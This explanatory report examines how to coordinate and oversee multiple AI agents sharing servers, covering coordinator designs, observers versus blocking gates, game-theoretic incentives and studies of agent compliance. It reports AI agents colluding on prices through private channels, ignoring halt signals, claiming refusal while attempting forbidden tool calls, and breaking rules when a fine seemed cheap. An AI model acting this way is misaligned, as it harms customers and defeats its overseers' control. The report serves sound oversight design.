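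Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, did use a live coordinator. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, all with the same tools and computing budget. In the central teams, one agent divided the task, checked the results and combined them. In the peer teams, all the agents could talk to one another and debated until they agreed. The table gives the average score of a single agent and the percentage by which each kind of team scored higher or lower.

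| Task | Single agent's score | Central coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repair | 0.522 | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Peers did better on three of these tasks and the central coordinator on two. The two structures never differed by more than nine percentage points on a task, while each structure's results on its best and worst tasks differed by well over a hundred. Performance depended far more on whether the work could be split than on who split it. Agents can study a company's filings, news and operations separately, but crafting an object in Minecraft is a short series of dependent steps, so dividing it only adds messages. On a sixth benchmark, which tests work at a computer's command line, a central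 coordinator lowered the score by 19.2%, while agents that never communicated raised it by 1.7%.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused as errors passed between agents. Compared with 1 for a single agent, the figure was 17.2 for agents working separately, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 with a coordinator. These differences are weaker evidence for a coordinator than they appear. The rate of failed tasks varied much less, at about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's, and the extra-work estimate no longer helped to explain performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency.

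The newest models in those tests were from 2025, and later models coordinate differently. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in twelve hours. It told some swarms to form teams, told others which teams to form, and in a third group named one agent chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

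The choice of model mattered more. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but completed few because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

Anthropic gave the chief agent a title and told the others to obey it, but described no power to reject their code or remove them. The chief's decisions held only if the others followed them. The experiment suggests that naming a coordinator in the instructions achieves little by itself, but it does not show how a chief with the power to enforce its decisions would have done.

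Another of Anthropic's experiments shows why one decision-maker can be better than a group. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups using other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

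A real coordinator has all the facts only if the agents report them honestly. Anthropic tested this too, with an agent that chose routes from the reports of four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept its accuracy near 85%, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A coordinator for the ten servers should therefore read the number of working machines from the system rather than from the agents' reports.

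Peers can also resolve conflicts among themselves in ways that harm others. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's prices through a public list. In both cases, customers would have paid higher prices.

In the studies by Mieczkowski and Kim, each team worked on one task for one user. The cost, reliability and patching agents have separate jobs and different measures of success, so they have less reason to defer to each other. With three agents, each could work freely and send only the actions that affect the shared count to a coordinator. This would avoid most of the delay that supporters of peer arrangements object to.

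### Objections to central command

Critics object to concentrating coordination or command in one party, and some of their objections apply even if that party is competent and honest.

If every action depends on one party, its failure can stop everything. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems built from several language-model agents, lists this as a drawback of a central controller, along with the difficulty of handling more agents. One remedy is to run copies of the controller, as Gosmar and Dahl suggest when they recommend spreading a proxy's load. The company can also decide in advance that if the gate on the ten servers stops responding, all removals are blocked until it recovers. The company would pay for idle machines and delay some updates, but the failure would not cause any server to be removed.

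Favouritism is harder to rule out. The hosting firm could give its own patching agent the quiet hours and make the cost agent wait. A rule that rejects any action leaving fewer than eight servers gives the firm little room for this, because it applies regardless of whose agent makes the request, but a scheduler has more discretion. The company can ask the firm to publish how it allocates hours and record every refusal. It can also take disputes to an arbitrator, though any ruling will come long after the night in question.

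Concentrated power is dangerous even when its holder is impartial. The coordinator agent that Gosmar and Dahl propose writes the detection rules, receives the alarms and imposes the penalty, so an attacker who took it over could expel any agent and suppress the alarms about it. The remedy is to divide these powers so that the party that can stop an agent cannot also rewrite the rules or delete the records. This slows the response to emergencies, so the company might let one engineer suspend an agent immediately but require a second person to make the removal permanent.

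If the participants can command each other, the quickest or least scrupulous one still becomes the central commander, even though nobody chose it. In Anthropic's contest over the program with three target languages, the agents could lock each other out because they all had administrator rights on the shared machine.

The objections are reasons to keep central command of the ten servers narrow. One party can enforce the minimum of eight and suspend an agent that is doing damage, but it has no say in how the agents pursue their goals above that minimum.

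### Responsibility without authority

However the company divides these powers, it must also decide who answers for the result. Reid and colleagues say that an identifiable party should answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on what it may do. This is straightforward when the same party can change all three. It becomes a problem when a person must prevent an outcome but has no means of doing so. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this a responsibility–authority double bind.

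In the rented-server example, the company makes the engineer on duty responsible for keeping eight servers working. At two in the morning, she sees that the patching agent is about to take a needed server offline. She can only message the hosting firm, and the number of working servers falls to seven. The next morning, the company asks why she let this happen, even though she couldn't stop the agent.

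Blaming the engineer would be unfair and could also leave the problem unfixed. The company might train her to watch more closely, or hire a second person to watch with her, but the patching agent could still take the machine because nobody would have gained the power to stop it. She might also learn to protect herself by sending warnings about everything, which would make the important ones harder to notice.

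Giving an observer the power to stop agents is not always the right solution. The Minecraft Observer was not responsible for winning the game or keeping the players alive, and Faldor and colleagues could judge it on the accuracy of its reports. An observer whose job is to notice and report can do it well without authority. Its reports may not be enough to prevent interference, however, and somebody with authority has to be responsible for responding to them.

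The opposite mismatch, control without liability, is also harmful. A hosting firm that can suspend a company's agents but pays nothing for the business the company loses has little reason to investigate first. A contract that makes the firm pay for unjustified suspensions would give it a reason, although too large a penalty could make it hesitate in a real emergency.

Before assigning a duty, the company can ask which action would fulfil it and whether the person responsible could take that action in time. The engineer on the rented servers fails this test. She would pass if her duty were to call the hosting firm within a minute of an alarm and the firm were responsible for acting on the call.

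### What an official standard assigns

The Australian Government's AI technical standard has an addendum on agentic AI, which requires government agencies to continuously monitor each agent and how it interacts with its environment. The addendum suggests that this may include watching for conflicts between agents and making sure there is a way to resolve them. It also suggests dividing the monitoring work so that duties do not overlap.

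Under a separate provision, agencies should establish a "control tower", a central layer that monitors all the agents and manages their operation. The tower may collect data in real time, keep audit records, and recommend or automate the response to an incident. A tower that only recommends responses is an observer in the sense used here, while one that automates them is also a commander or a gate. The addendum leaves the choice between recommending and automating to the agency.

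Monitoring its agents is a "must" for an agency, but creating a central body that could act on the results is only a "should". An agency could therefore meet the monitoring requirement with a team that sees every conflict but has no power to stop any, unless it separately gives someone that power.

As the deployer, the agency has a duty to monitor, which is easiest to fulfil when it controls the whole environment. If its agent shares a platform with other organisations' agents, the agency would need the platform's help to deal with a conflict, and would have to secure that help in the terms it agrees to when it joins.

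## When warnings alone can prevent interference

An observer can warn the patching agent that the number of working servers is falling, but cannot stop the agent. Warnings are enough if the company can tolerate the number occasionally falling below eight and the agent is likely to wait when warned. If the number must never fall below eight, the company needs a guarantee, which warnings cannot provide.

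### What an observer can guarantee

Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) presents a theory of systems that change through separate events, such as a packet arriving or a machine breaking down. A supervisor can disable some of these events, called controllable, but cannot prevent the others, called uncontrollable. The supervisor both monitors and controls the system, since it sees every event as it occurs and decides which controllable events to allow next.

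In their example, a cat and a mouse share a maze of five rooms, where each door lets only one of the animals through. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It must keep the animals out of the same room and leave them a way back to their starting rooms, but otherwise give them as much freedom as possible. It does this by shutting the mouse in its room as soon as the cat leaves its own, or shutting the cat in if the mouse leaves first. The door that stays open does no harm because the supervisor closes others in time.

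Ramadge and Wonham prove when such control is possible. Let *L* be the set of all sequences of events that the system can produce, *K* the set of acceptable ones and *Σ*ᵤ the set of uncontrollable events. *K* must include the beginnings of its own sequences, because the system passes through the beginning of a sequence to reach its end. A supervisor can then confine the system to exactly *K* if, and only if,

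*KΣ*ᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

In words, if the system has behaved acceptably so far and an uncontrollable event can come next, the result must still be acceptable.

An observer is a supervisor with no controllable events. The empty sequence, before anything has happened, is acceptable. Any event that can come first is uncontrollable, so it must be acceptable too, and the same holds for every later event. *K* therefore has to contain every sequence in *L*, and the observer can guarantee nothing beyond what the agents would do anyway. For example, if two agents can take the count to six by acting on old numbers, they can still do so while an observer watches every step.

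A supervisor with partial control can sometimes guarantee an acceptable outcome by keeping a margin. On the rented servers, the company can block its own cost agent but not the hosting firm's patching agent. Suppose the patching agent never has more than two servers out at once. Hardware failures aside, the company can keep eight of the ten working by blocking every removal the cost agent requests, but it gives up the savings. If the patching agent could take out three at once, no restriction on the cost agent could guarantee eight. Ramadge and Wonham show that there is always one least restrictive way to stay within the acceptable sequences, but it may allow nothing.

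The company could add warnings to the model as events, but this changes nothing if the agent can ignore them, because the sequences in which it does so remain possible. If the developer builds the agent to always halt on a warning, those sequences disappear and the company has its guarantee. But the warning is then a stop command, and the guarantee depends on the developer having built the agent correctly.

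### The chance that a warning works

The theory counts a sequence as possible however unlikely it is. A warning can still make a clash less likely by changing what an agent chooses to do. For that to happen, the observer has to detect the coming clash, the warning has to arrive before the agent acts, and the agent has to comply:

P(prevented) = P(detected) × P(in time, if detected) × P(complies, if warned in time)

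Suppose, for illustration, that the observer has a 0.9 chance of detecting a clash and a 0.6 chance of warning the agents in time once it has detected one, and that the agents have a 0.8 chance of holding back when warned in time. The product of these chances is about 0.43. Out of 100 clashes, the observer would detect 90 and give timely warning of 54, and the agents would hold back in about 43.

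Each probability applies only to cases that passed the previous stage. If a company measured compliance across all its warnings, it would include late ones, which no agent could have obeyed. Multiplying that compliance rate by the probability that a warning arrives in time would then count lateness twice.

A gate holds each action until it has finished checking, so it is never late. If it detects the same 90% of clashes and its block holds in 99% of those, it prevents 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 89% of all clashes. The 1% failure rate allows for agents that find another route. A gate that only has to count servers should detect nearly every breach and so prevent a larger share.

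The difference grows with the number of clashes. If ten clashes arise independently, the gate stops all ten about one time in three, while warnings stop all ten about one time in 4,400.

In this example, the company would gain most from earlier warnings. The number of clashes prevented would rise from 43 to 48 if every clash were detected, to 54 if agents obeyed every warning, and to 72 if every warning came in time. The company might therefore do better to have the patching agent announce each update a few minutes ahead than to rewrite the instructions about obeying warnings.

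False alarms reduce the benefit. Suppose the agents take 1,000 actions, of which ten would cause a clash, and the observer also raises an alarm over 5% of the 990 harmless ones. If warnings are as likely as before to arrive in time and be heeded, they prevent about 4 clashes and cause 24 needless delays. The gate prevents about 9 clashes and causes 49 needless delays. If a clash costs $1,000 and a needless delay $50, warnings save about $3,130 and the gate about $6,460. But the gate also holds all 1,000 actions while it checks them, and if that checking costs more than about $3.30 per action, warnings save more.

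False alarms can also make agents less willing to comply. In the example, only 15% of the alarms are correct. An agent that cares only about its own results will wait if

P(warning is correct) × its own loss from the clash > its own cost of waiting

At 15%, the clash has to be about 6.5 times as bad for the agent as waiting. If the hosting firm scores its patching agent only on the number of updates installed, an outage doesn't lower the score, so the agent has no reason to heed even a perfect warning.

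### When self-interested agents follow advice

Compliance has to be measured on the agents concerned, but game theory can show in advance when an agent has a reason to comply. Aumann (1987) uses the game of Chicken in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. In this game, each of two players wants to press ahead while the other gives way. The table applies his payoffs to the cost agent and the patching agent on a night when each wants to take two servers. The first number in each cell is the cost agent's payoff and the second is the patching agent's.

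| | Patching agent waits | Patching agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent waits | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Cost agent acts | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both act, the service fails and both get nothing. If the other agent waits with probability *x*, acting gives an agent 7*x* on average and waiting gives it 6*x* + 2(1 − *x*), so acting is better only when *x* is above two thirds.

Without advice, the agents have three Nash equilibria, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In two of them, one agent always acts and receives 7, while the other always waits and receives 2. In the third, each agent independently waits with probability two thirds. This is fair, but both agents act on one night in nine, and each averages only 4⅔.

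Now add an observer that recommends what to do. It picks one of the three outcomes without a failure, each with probability one third, and tells each agent only its own part. An agent has two possible messages to consider, assuming that the other agent will obey:

- If the message is "act", the other agent must have been told to wait. Acting pays 7 and waiting pays 6, so the agent acts.
- If the message is "wait", the other agent is equally likely to be waiting or acting. Waiting pays (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and acting pays (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the agent waits.

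Both agents obey and never clash, and each averages (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, compared with 4.5 if they took turns acting. Aumann calls such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. The observer has only given each agent some information about what the other will do, leaving the payoffs and available actions unchanged.

The arrangement works only if the messages stay private. An agent told to wait would act if it learned that the other agent was also waiting, because it would get 7 instead of 6. A dashboard showing both recommendations to the agents would look like better coordination, but it could lead them to ignore the advice.

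Preventing interference with warnings alone also depends on trust, because an agent told to act should do so only if it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other will obey the order to wait. Aumann's main theorem assumes that the players are rational, that all of them know this about each other, and that their beliefs differ only because they have different information. Agents from three developers may not meet those conditions.

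### When advice makes no difference

In other situations, an agent gains by ignoring the advice no matter what the others do. For example, two agents from different firms might share one daily allowance for a software service. Each can limit its use or take as much as it likes. The payoffs below make this a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Second agent restrains itself | Second agent overuses |
|---|---|---|
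| First agent restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent overuses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent shows restraint, an agent gets 5 from overuse and 3 from restraint. If the other overuses, it gets 1 from overuse and 0 from restraint. Advice to show restraint therefore fails, because nothing an observer could reveal about the other agent would make restraint the better choice. Both agents end up with 1, although both could have had 3. Aumann makes the same point about advice in a version with slightly different payoffs.

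A penalty changes this. Suppose an agent that overuses the service pays a penalty *F*, and the observer detects overuse with probability *q*. Against an agent that restrains itself, overuse now pays 5 − *qF* on average, which is less than 3 only if

*qF* > 2

When the other agent overuses, the expected penalty *qF* only has to exceed 1 to make restraint the better choice, so a value above 2 is enough in both cases. If the observer cannot impose a penalty, *F* = 0, so *qF* is zero even if the observer detects all overuse.

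The penalty needed to deter overuse depends on how accurate the observer is. An observer that catches 90% of overuse needs a penalty of just over 2.2, while one that catches 10% needs more than 20. False accusations raise the required penalty because restrained agents are sometimes punished too. If the observer blames a restrained agent with probability *r*, the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*F* > 2. With *q* at 0.9 and *r* at 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 2.5. If the observer accuses innocent and guilty agents equally often, no penalty is large enough to deter overuse.

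Advice can make a smaller penalty work. Suppose the observer chooses with equal probability whether to tell both agents to restrain themselves, let only the first overuse the service without penalty, or let only the second do so. As in Chicken, each agent hears only its own instruction. An agent told to restrain itself gets (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 on average if it obeys, and (5 + 1)/2 − *qF* = 3 − *qF* if it does not. It therefore obeys once *qF* exceeds 1.5, whereas without the advice *qF* would have to exceed 2. The average payoff is 2.67, less than the 3 from full restraint but far more than the 1 each agent gets when both overuse the service.

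The agents may also be able to penalise each other. If they meet repeatedly, each can limit its use of the service until the other overuses it, and then stop limiting its use for good. An agent that cheats gets 5 once and 1 each time after that, instead of 3 every time. If it cares only about its total payoff, it gains nothing by cheating as long as each meeting has at least an even chance of being followed by another. An observer with no authority is useful here because an agent can respond only to overuse that it knows about. But the agents must impose the penalty themselves, so they have to recognise each other when they meet again. This is hard in an open environment, where an agent can return under a new name.

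### An outsider that can pay

An outsider that can offer agents money but cannot give them orders has more power than an observer and less than a commander. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) study such an outsider in *K-Implementation*. It cannot change the rules, forbid any action or make the agents pay. It can only promise them payments that depend on what they do. It has to see their actions, and they have to believe that it will pay.

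In the opening example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, and one alone on the slow machine gets 4. If they share a machine, each gets half of what it would get alone on that machine. To keep them apart, the outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one.

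The first agent now does better on the fast machine whatever the second agent does. It gets 13 instead of 4 if the second agent is also on the fast machine, and 6 instead of 2 if the second agent is on the slow one. The second agent always does better on the slow machine, where it gets 4 instead of 3 if the first agent is on the fast machine, and 12 instead of 6 if the first agent is also on the slow one. The first agent therefore chooses the fast machine and the second chooses the slow one, so neither condition for payment is met and the outsider pays nothing.

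The letter *k* stands for the most that the outsider has to pay when the agents respond sensibly. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that an agent will not choose an action if another is never worse and sometimes better. To bring about one particular outcome, the outsider works out how much each agent could gain by departing from it alone, and adds up these gains:

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ max [*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*)]

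Here *z* is the desired outcome, *U*ᵢ is agent *i*'s payoff, and *x*ᵢ is any action that agent *i* could take while the others keep to *z*. The sum is zero exactly when *z* is a Nash equilibrium. The outsider can then get the agents to *z* with promises that it never has to keep.

Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because each agent could gain 2 by switching to overuse. The outsider could remove this incentive by promising 2 to each agent that restrains itself, for a total cost of 4 if both do. An agent would then get 5 from either choice if the other is restrained, and 2 from restraint but 1 from overuse if the other overuses. Mutual restraint raises the agents' combined payoff from 2 to 6, a gain equal to the outsider's cost. The scheme is therefore worth paying for only if somebody else benefits, such as the customers of the two firms. A credible penalty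 is cheaper, because nobody pays it when everyone complies, but it requires authority that this outsider lacks.

Promises of payment can also strengthen the advice in Chicken. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outsider can implement any correlated equilibrium at no cost. With the payoffs above, the outsider could promise 15 to any agent that follows its recommendation when the other does not. Each agent then does best by obeying, whether or not it trusts the other to obey, so both obey and the outsider pays nothing.

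The promise creates a different risk if one company owns both agents, because the company could gain by having one of them ignore a warning. When the observer has told both to wait, they would normally get 12 between them. If one acts anyway, it gets 7 and the other gets 2 plus the promised 15, for a total of 24. An outsider making such promises should therefore know who owns the agents and be able to cover the payments if the plan fails.

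Finding the cheapest promises can also be difficult. The formula gives the price directly for a single desired outcome, but if several outcomes would be acceptable, finding the lowest price is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the game grows. Small changes to an offer can affect the price. In a two-player example from *Game Implementation* (2022), the promises first cost 1.1 in total, and changing only those made to the second player lowers that cost.

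Agents that can pay each other may still reach an inefficient result. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) cites earlier work by Jackson and Wilkie showing that this can happen when players make binding offers to each other, even if they know everything about the game and contracts cost nothing. The same paper cites research by Zhang and colleagues on outside payments that steer programs as they learn from experience. Some trading and pricing agents behave more like these programs than like agents that reason perfectly from the start.

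### What talk and sanctions did among people

In a single prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate should be worthless, because each side gains by breaking it. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this idea with people who shared a common-pool resource. Such a resource shrinks as people take from it, and it is hard to keep anyone out. Fisheries and groundwater basins are examples.

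The experiments compared three arrangements. In one, participants could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed (the "covenants" of the title). In another, they could repeatedly sanction each other but could not talk (the "swords"). In the third, they talked once and could then impose sanctions. No outside authority was involved in any of them.

In the laboratory experiments that Ostrom (2009) summarises in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, people who could not communicate took too much from the shared resource. When they could talk, they took less and earned more as a group, though game theory predicted that talk would make no difference. Mestelman and colleagues (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, call the power of non-binding communication a major thesis of this research. They say it suggests that users may be able to manage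 a resource efficiently without an outside regulator.

Later experiments found that talking helps, but their results differ on whether sanctions add anything. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* reports that letting participants punish each other did not increase cooperation or the yield of the resource, whether or not they could also make agreements. Non-binding agreements worked significantly better. *Covenants before the swords*, which examined groups whose members differed from one another, reports that talking enabled most groups to reach an agreement and that the threat of punishment discouraged members from breaking it.

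Those mixed groups used far fewer sanctions when they talked first. Punishment that came before any talk left a history that made a later agreement less likely. But most of the agreements aimed at equality and left the groups earning well below the possible maximum.

These findings are a good reason to let agents discuss a shared limit before anyone starts penalising them, but they are weaker support for having an observer send warnings. The participants discussed an agreement that would apply to all of them, whereas an observer may send a warning without allowing a reply and ask the recipient to give something up. People may also keep a promise because they value fairness or dislike being thought dishonest. An agent built on a language model may imitate this, but a program that adjusts prices or server numbers to maximise a score has no such motive unless its developer adds one.

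An observer that encourages agents to settle matters themselves should also check who loses from the settlement, given how the sellers in Anthropic's experiment used their private channel.

### What to check before relying on warnings

A designer can test whether warnings are likely to be enough with a few questions about the agents and the rule at stake.

| Question | How to check | On the ten servers |
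|---|---|---|
| Is an occasional breach tolerable? | Compare the harm from one breach with the cost of blocking actions | Probably not for the minimum of eight, which a simple gate can protect |
| Is there time to change course? | Measure the gap between the first sign of an action and its effect, and compare it with the time needed to detect, send and read a warning | Only if the patching agent announces its updates in advance |
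| Do the agent's instructions allow it to wait? | Read its objective and thresholds | The patching agent can wait an hour, but the cost and reliability agents will repeat their loop until someone changes their thresholds |
| Does the agent gain by complying? | Compare its own cost of waiting with its own expected loss from the clash, allowing for false alarms | Yes, if its deployer counts outages in its score |
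| If not, can someone make compliance worthwhile? | Check that the expected penalty or promised payment exceeds what the agent gains by ignoring the warning | On the rented servers, only through the contract with the hosting firm |

The company can measure timing and compliance by staging clashes on spare machines and warning the agents as it would on a real night. This may take more trials than the company expects, because an agent that obeys all 20 staged warnings could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be one that ignores about one warning in seven.

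## Tests of warnings, monitoring and blocking on AI agents

Some staged tests of agents built on language models measure whether silent monitoring changes what an agent does. Others measure whether an agent obeys a request to stop, or whether blocking an action prevents the harm. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the other two.

### Watching an agent that does not know it

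Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared logging AI models' forbidden tool calls with blocking them. They gave six models from six developers mock tools for work in fields such as finance, law and server management, then asked for data that the models were not supposed to retrieve. Many requests used manipulation, such as claiming a false emergency. In the unmonitored mode, nothing checked the models' tool calls. In the observe mode, a program logged forbidden calls but did not block them. In the enforce mode, it blocked them and removed personal data from what the tools returned. The results cover 17,420 runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests.

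A run counted as safe if the model attempted no forbidden call. Silent observation did not significantly change any model's share of safe runs when the prompt had no safety instruction, and the largest difference was 2.7 percentage points. The comparison had about 252 runs per model in each mode, so it could reliably detect only differences of about ten points or more.

Any difference between the two modes would have been surprising, because the models did not know they were being observed and their prompts, tools and tool responses were the same in both. The result shows that the logging program did not disturb the agents. It does not test open monitoring, where an agent knows that somebody is watching and might behave better because of it.

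*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) uses a design that could separate the possible effects. One group of agents is told that university researchers are recording and evaluating its responses. A second group gets the same message without any mention of the university. A third is told that nobody is watching, and a fourth that researchers are the intended audience but are not monitoring the session. The fourth group is useful because an agent may write differently for an expert reader even if that reader is not monitoring it. To use this design on the ten servers, the company would have to count actions, such as each time the patching agent rechecks the number of working servers before an update.

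Monitors would need to check the agents' tool calls as well as what they write. When Cartagena and Teixeira's prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused the request in writing in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%. An observer reading only GPT-5.2's final answers would have missed most of its attempts.

### Asking an agent to leave, slow down or stop

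Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, measured whether agents obey warnings. The paper proposes a standard line of text that a server sends through a channel the agent already reads, such as the notice that appears at login. The line carries one of four signals:

- Deny asks the agent to withdraw before it starts.
- Throttle lets it go ahead but asks it to limit its rate of requests.
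- Warn lets it go ahead but asks it to acknowledge the notice.
- Halt asks it to stop a task that is already under way.

The four signals don't block anything, so an agent with valid credentials can ignore them. To test the start of a task, Munirathinam asked agents to log in to a server and report its free disk space. In the mid-task test, agents checked the server's disk, memory, load and running programs, and received the halt signal after their first or second command.

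| Agent | Withdrew after a deny signal | Withdrew even though the prompt said the owner had authorised the task | Stopped after a halt signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | Not tested | 16 of 20 |
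| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Llama's figure covers only the three trials in which it registered the notice at all. In the other 17, it mostly produced garbled output.

Whether a model obeyed at the start of a task did not predict whether it would obey partway through. GPT-4o-mini always withdrew when denied permission but never stopped when told to halt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew only about half the time but stopped in 80% of trials. A company that tested its patching agent's obedience only before updates began could be badly wrong about what the agent would do during one.

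The authorisation result is harder to judge because the right choice depends on whether the owner really had approved the check. GPT-4o usually went ahead when its prompt included a statement that the owner had approved it. Claude Code trusted the server's own notice over the claim in its prompt. The deployer therefore has to tell the agent which source takes precedence.

The throttle and warn signals had very little effect. Agents sent about as many commands under a throttle signal as with no signal, and in 100 trials with a warn signal, no agent told its operator about the notice. No agent overreacted by withdrawing in the 176 trials where it saw one of these two milder signals.

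The two GPT-4o models did not stop for the halt signal however it arrived, but they mentioned it only when it came as a message in the conversation. In that case they mentioned it in all 20 trials but still finished the job, running about 2.5 more commands on average. When the signal came at the end of a command's output, they mentioned it in none of 20 trials. Munirathinam notes that the remaining commands only read information, so the agents may have been wrapping up rather than defying the request. They might behave differently if the next command did damage.

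An agent also has good reason to distrust a line like this, because an attacker who controlled a server could send the same line. If a developer trained agents to obey every halt signal in a command's output, anyone able to write to that output could stop them.

Munirathinam then moved the stop into the harness, where a program read every tool result and ended the agent's loop as soon as it found a halt signal. The program stopped all 120 runs across six models. On the same mock task, the models stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120 runs (23%), and 20 of those were Gemini's. Each of the other five models, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most five of 20 runs. If agents obeyed the warnings in the earlier calculation 23% of the time instead of the assumed 80%, the warnings would prevent about 13 clashes in 100 instead of 43.

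The perfect score was guaranteed, as Munirathinam says, because the program could not continue once it found the halt signal. The useful findings are that the program worked with the tool calls of six different models and stopped none of the 60 runs that had no halt signal. Using the program requires control of the harness, which the company lacks when the hosting firm runs the patching agent.

These are small trials on short tasks, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer agents. The differences between models are large enough that a company should test the agents it uses.

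### Rules that agents receive before they start

A standing instruction reaches an agent before it starts work, so it may be easier to follow than a signal that interrupts a task. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examined agents that change resources outside their own tasks as favours to other agents, bypassing the intended workflow. None of the agents in the experiment were hostile. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required stopped the favours, and the success rate for the resource owners' tasks stayed at 100%. Telling agents to send requests only through an administrator ended direct requests to owners but also suppressed cooperation.

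Instructions can also make an agent safer by making it do less. Cartagena and Teixeira tested a prompt that told models to check that each action was authorised and to explain when they could not comply. It raised the share of safe runs for all six models, and for GPT-5.2 the share rose from 31% to 73%. But GPT-5.2 used no tools in 67% of runs with this prompt, compared with 22% without it. In the runs where it did use tools, the safe share rose only from 11% to 15%. Doing nothing was often correct because most of the requests were illegitimate, but a patching agent that did the same would leave the servers without updates.

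The wording of a rule also matters when following it costs money. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) used twelve models from eleven developers as purchasing assistants. The prompt included a regulation requiring environmentally certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800.

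When the regulation was a plain command with no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Compliance fell in seven models when they were also told that a violation carried a $2,400 fine but an audit was unlikely. It fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4.

This is the opposite of what the penalty calculation predicts. An agent that cared only about money would break the rule with or without a small fine, though the fine should deter it slightly. Some of these models apparently treat a rule as binding unless it carries a fine, which makes them treat compliance as optional. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

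A participation agreement might therefore do better to forbid an action outright than to attach a small fine to it, at least in the text that the agents read. The fines in this experiment existed only in the prompt and no agent ever paid one, so the results do not show how agents would respond to penalties they had experienced. Compliance also varied greatly by model, from 43.5% for one to 89.5% for another across all the conditions that Okamoto and colleagues tried.

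### Blocking actions and acting on alarms

Blocking reduced leaks in all six models that Cartagena and Teixeira tested. They counted a leak when a model attempted a forbidden call and personal data then appeared in its answer. Without a safety instruction, blocking lowered the leak rate by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the smallest reduction, and by 31 for GLM-4.7, the largest. GLM-4.7's leak rate averaged 57% across the three modes, which implies that it was still about 36% with blocking. With the safety instruction, blocking lowered leak rates by only 2 to 13 points, because there were fewer leaks left to prevent.

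The models attempted forbidden calls about as often whether or not the program blocked them. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that blocking catches harmful actions without detectably deterring them. But a model learned of the blocking only when the program refused a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe, so their measure could hardly detect deterrence. A better test would tell agents about the blocking beforehand, or count how often they tried again after a refusal.

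A gate might make some agents less careful. In one run, Claude recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it but still tried to read four sensitive credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The program blocked the calls, which would have succeeded in the unmonitored mode. This is a single example, but it is a good reason not to let an agent assume there is a gate when there isn't one.

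Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, studied agents that already had a safety check but could ignore its result. In these agents, a model drafts a plan, reviews it for danger and revises it. Wang inserted a harmful step into the plan and put it back after every revision. In advisory mode, the software logged any safety flag from the review and let the run continue, while in enforcement mode any flag ended the run. Wang uses the term "enforcement gap" for the missing connection between raising a flag and stopping the run.

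In a pooled set of runs that included open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attacks succeeded in 48.3% of 203 runs without enforcement and 10.8% of 194 runs with it. In a separate set with five closed models, attack success rates were 26% to 58% without enforcement and 0% to 2% with it. Enforcement wrongly stopped four of 250 harmless runs.

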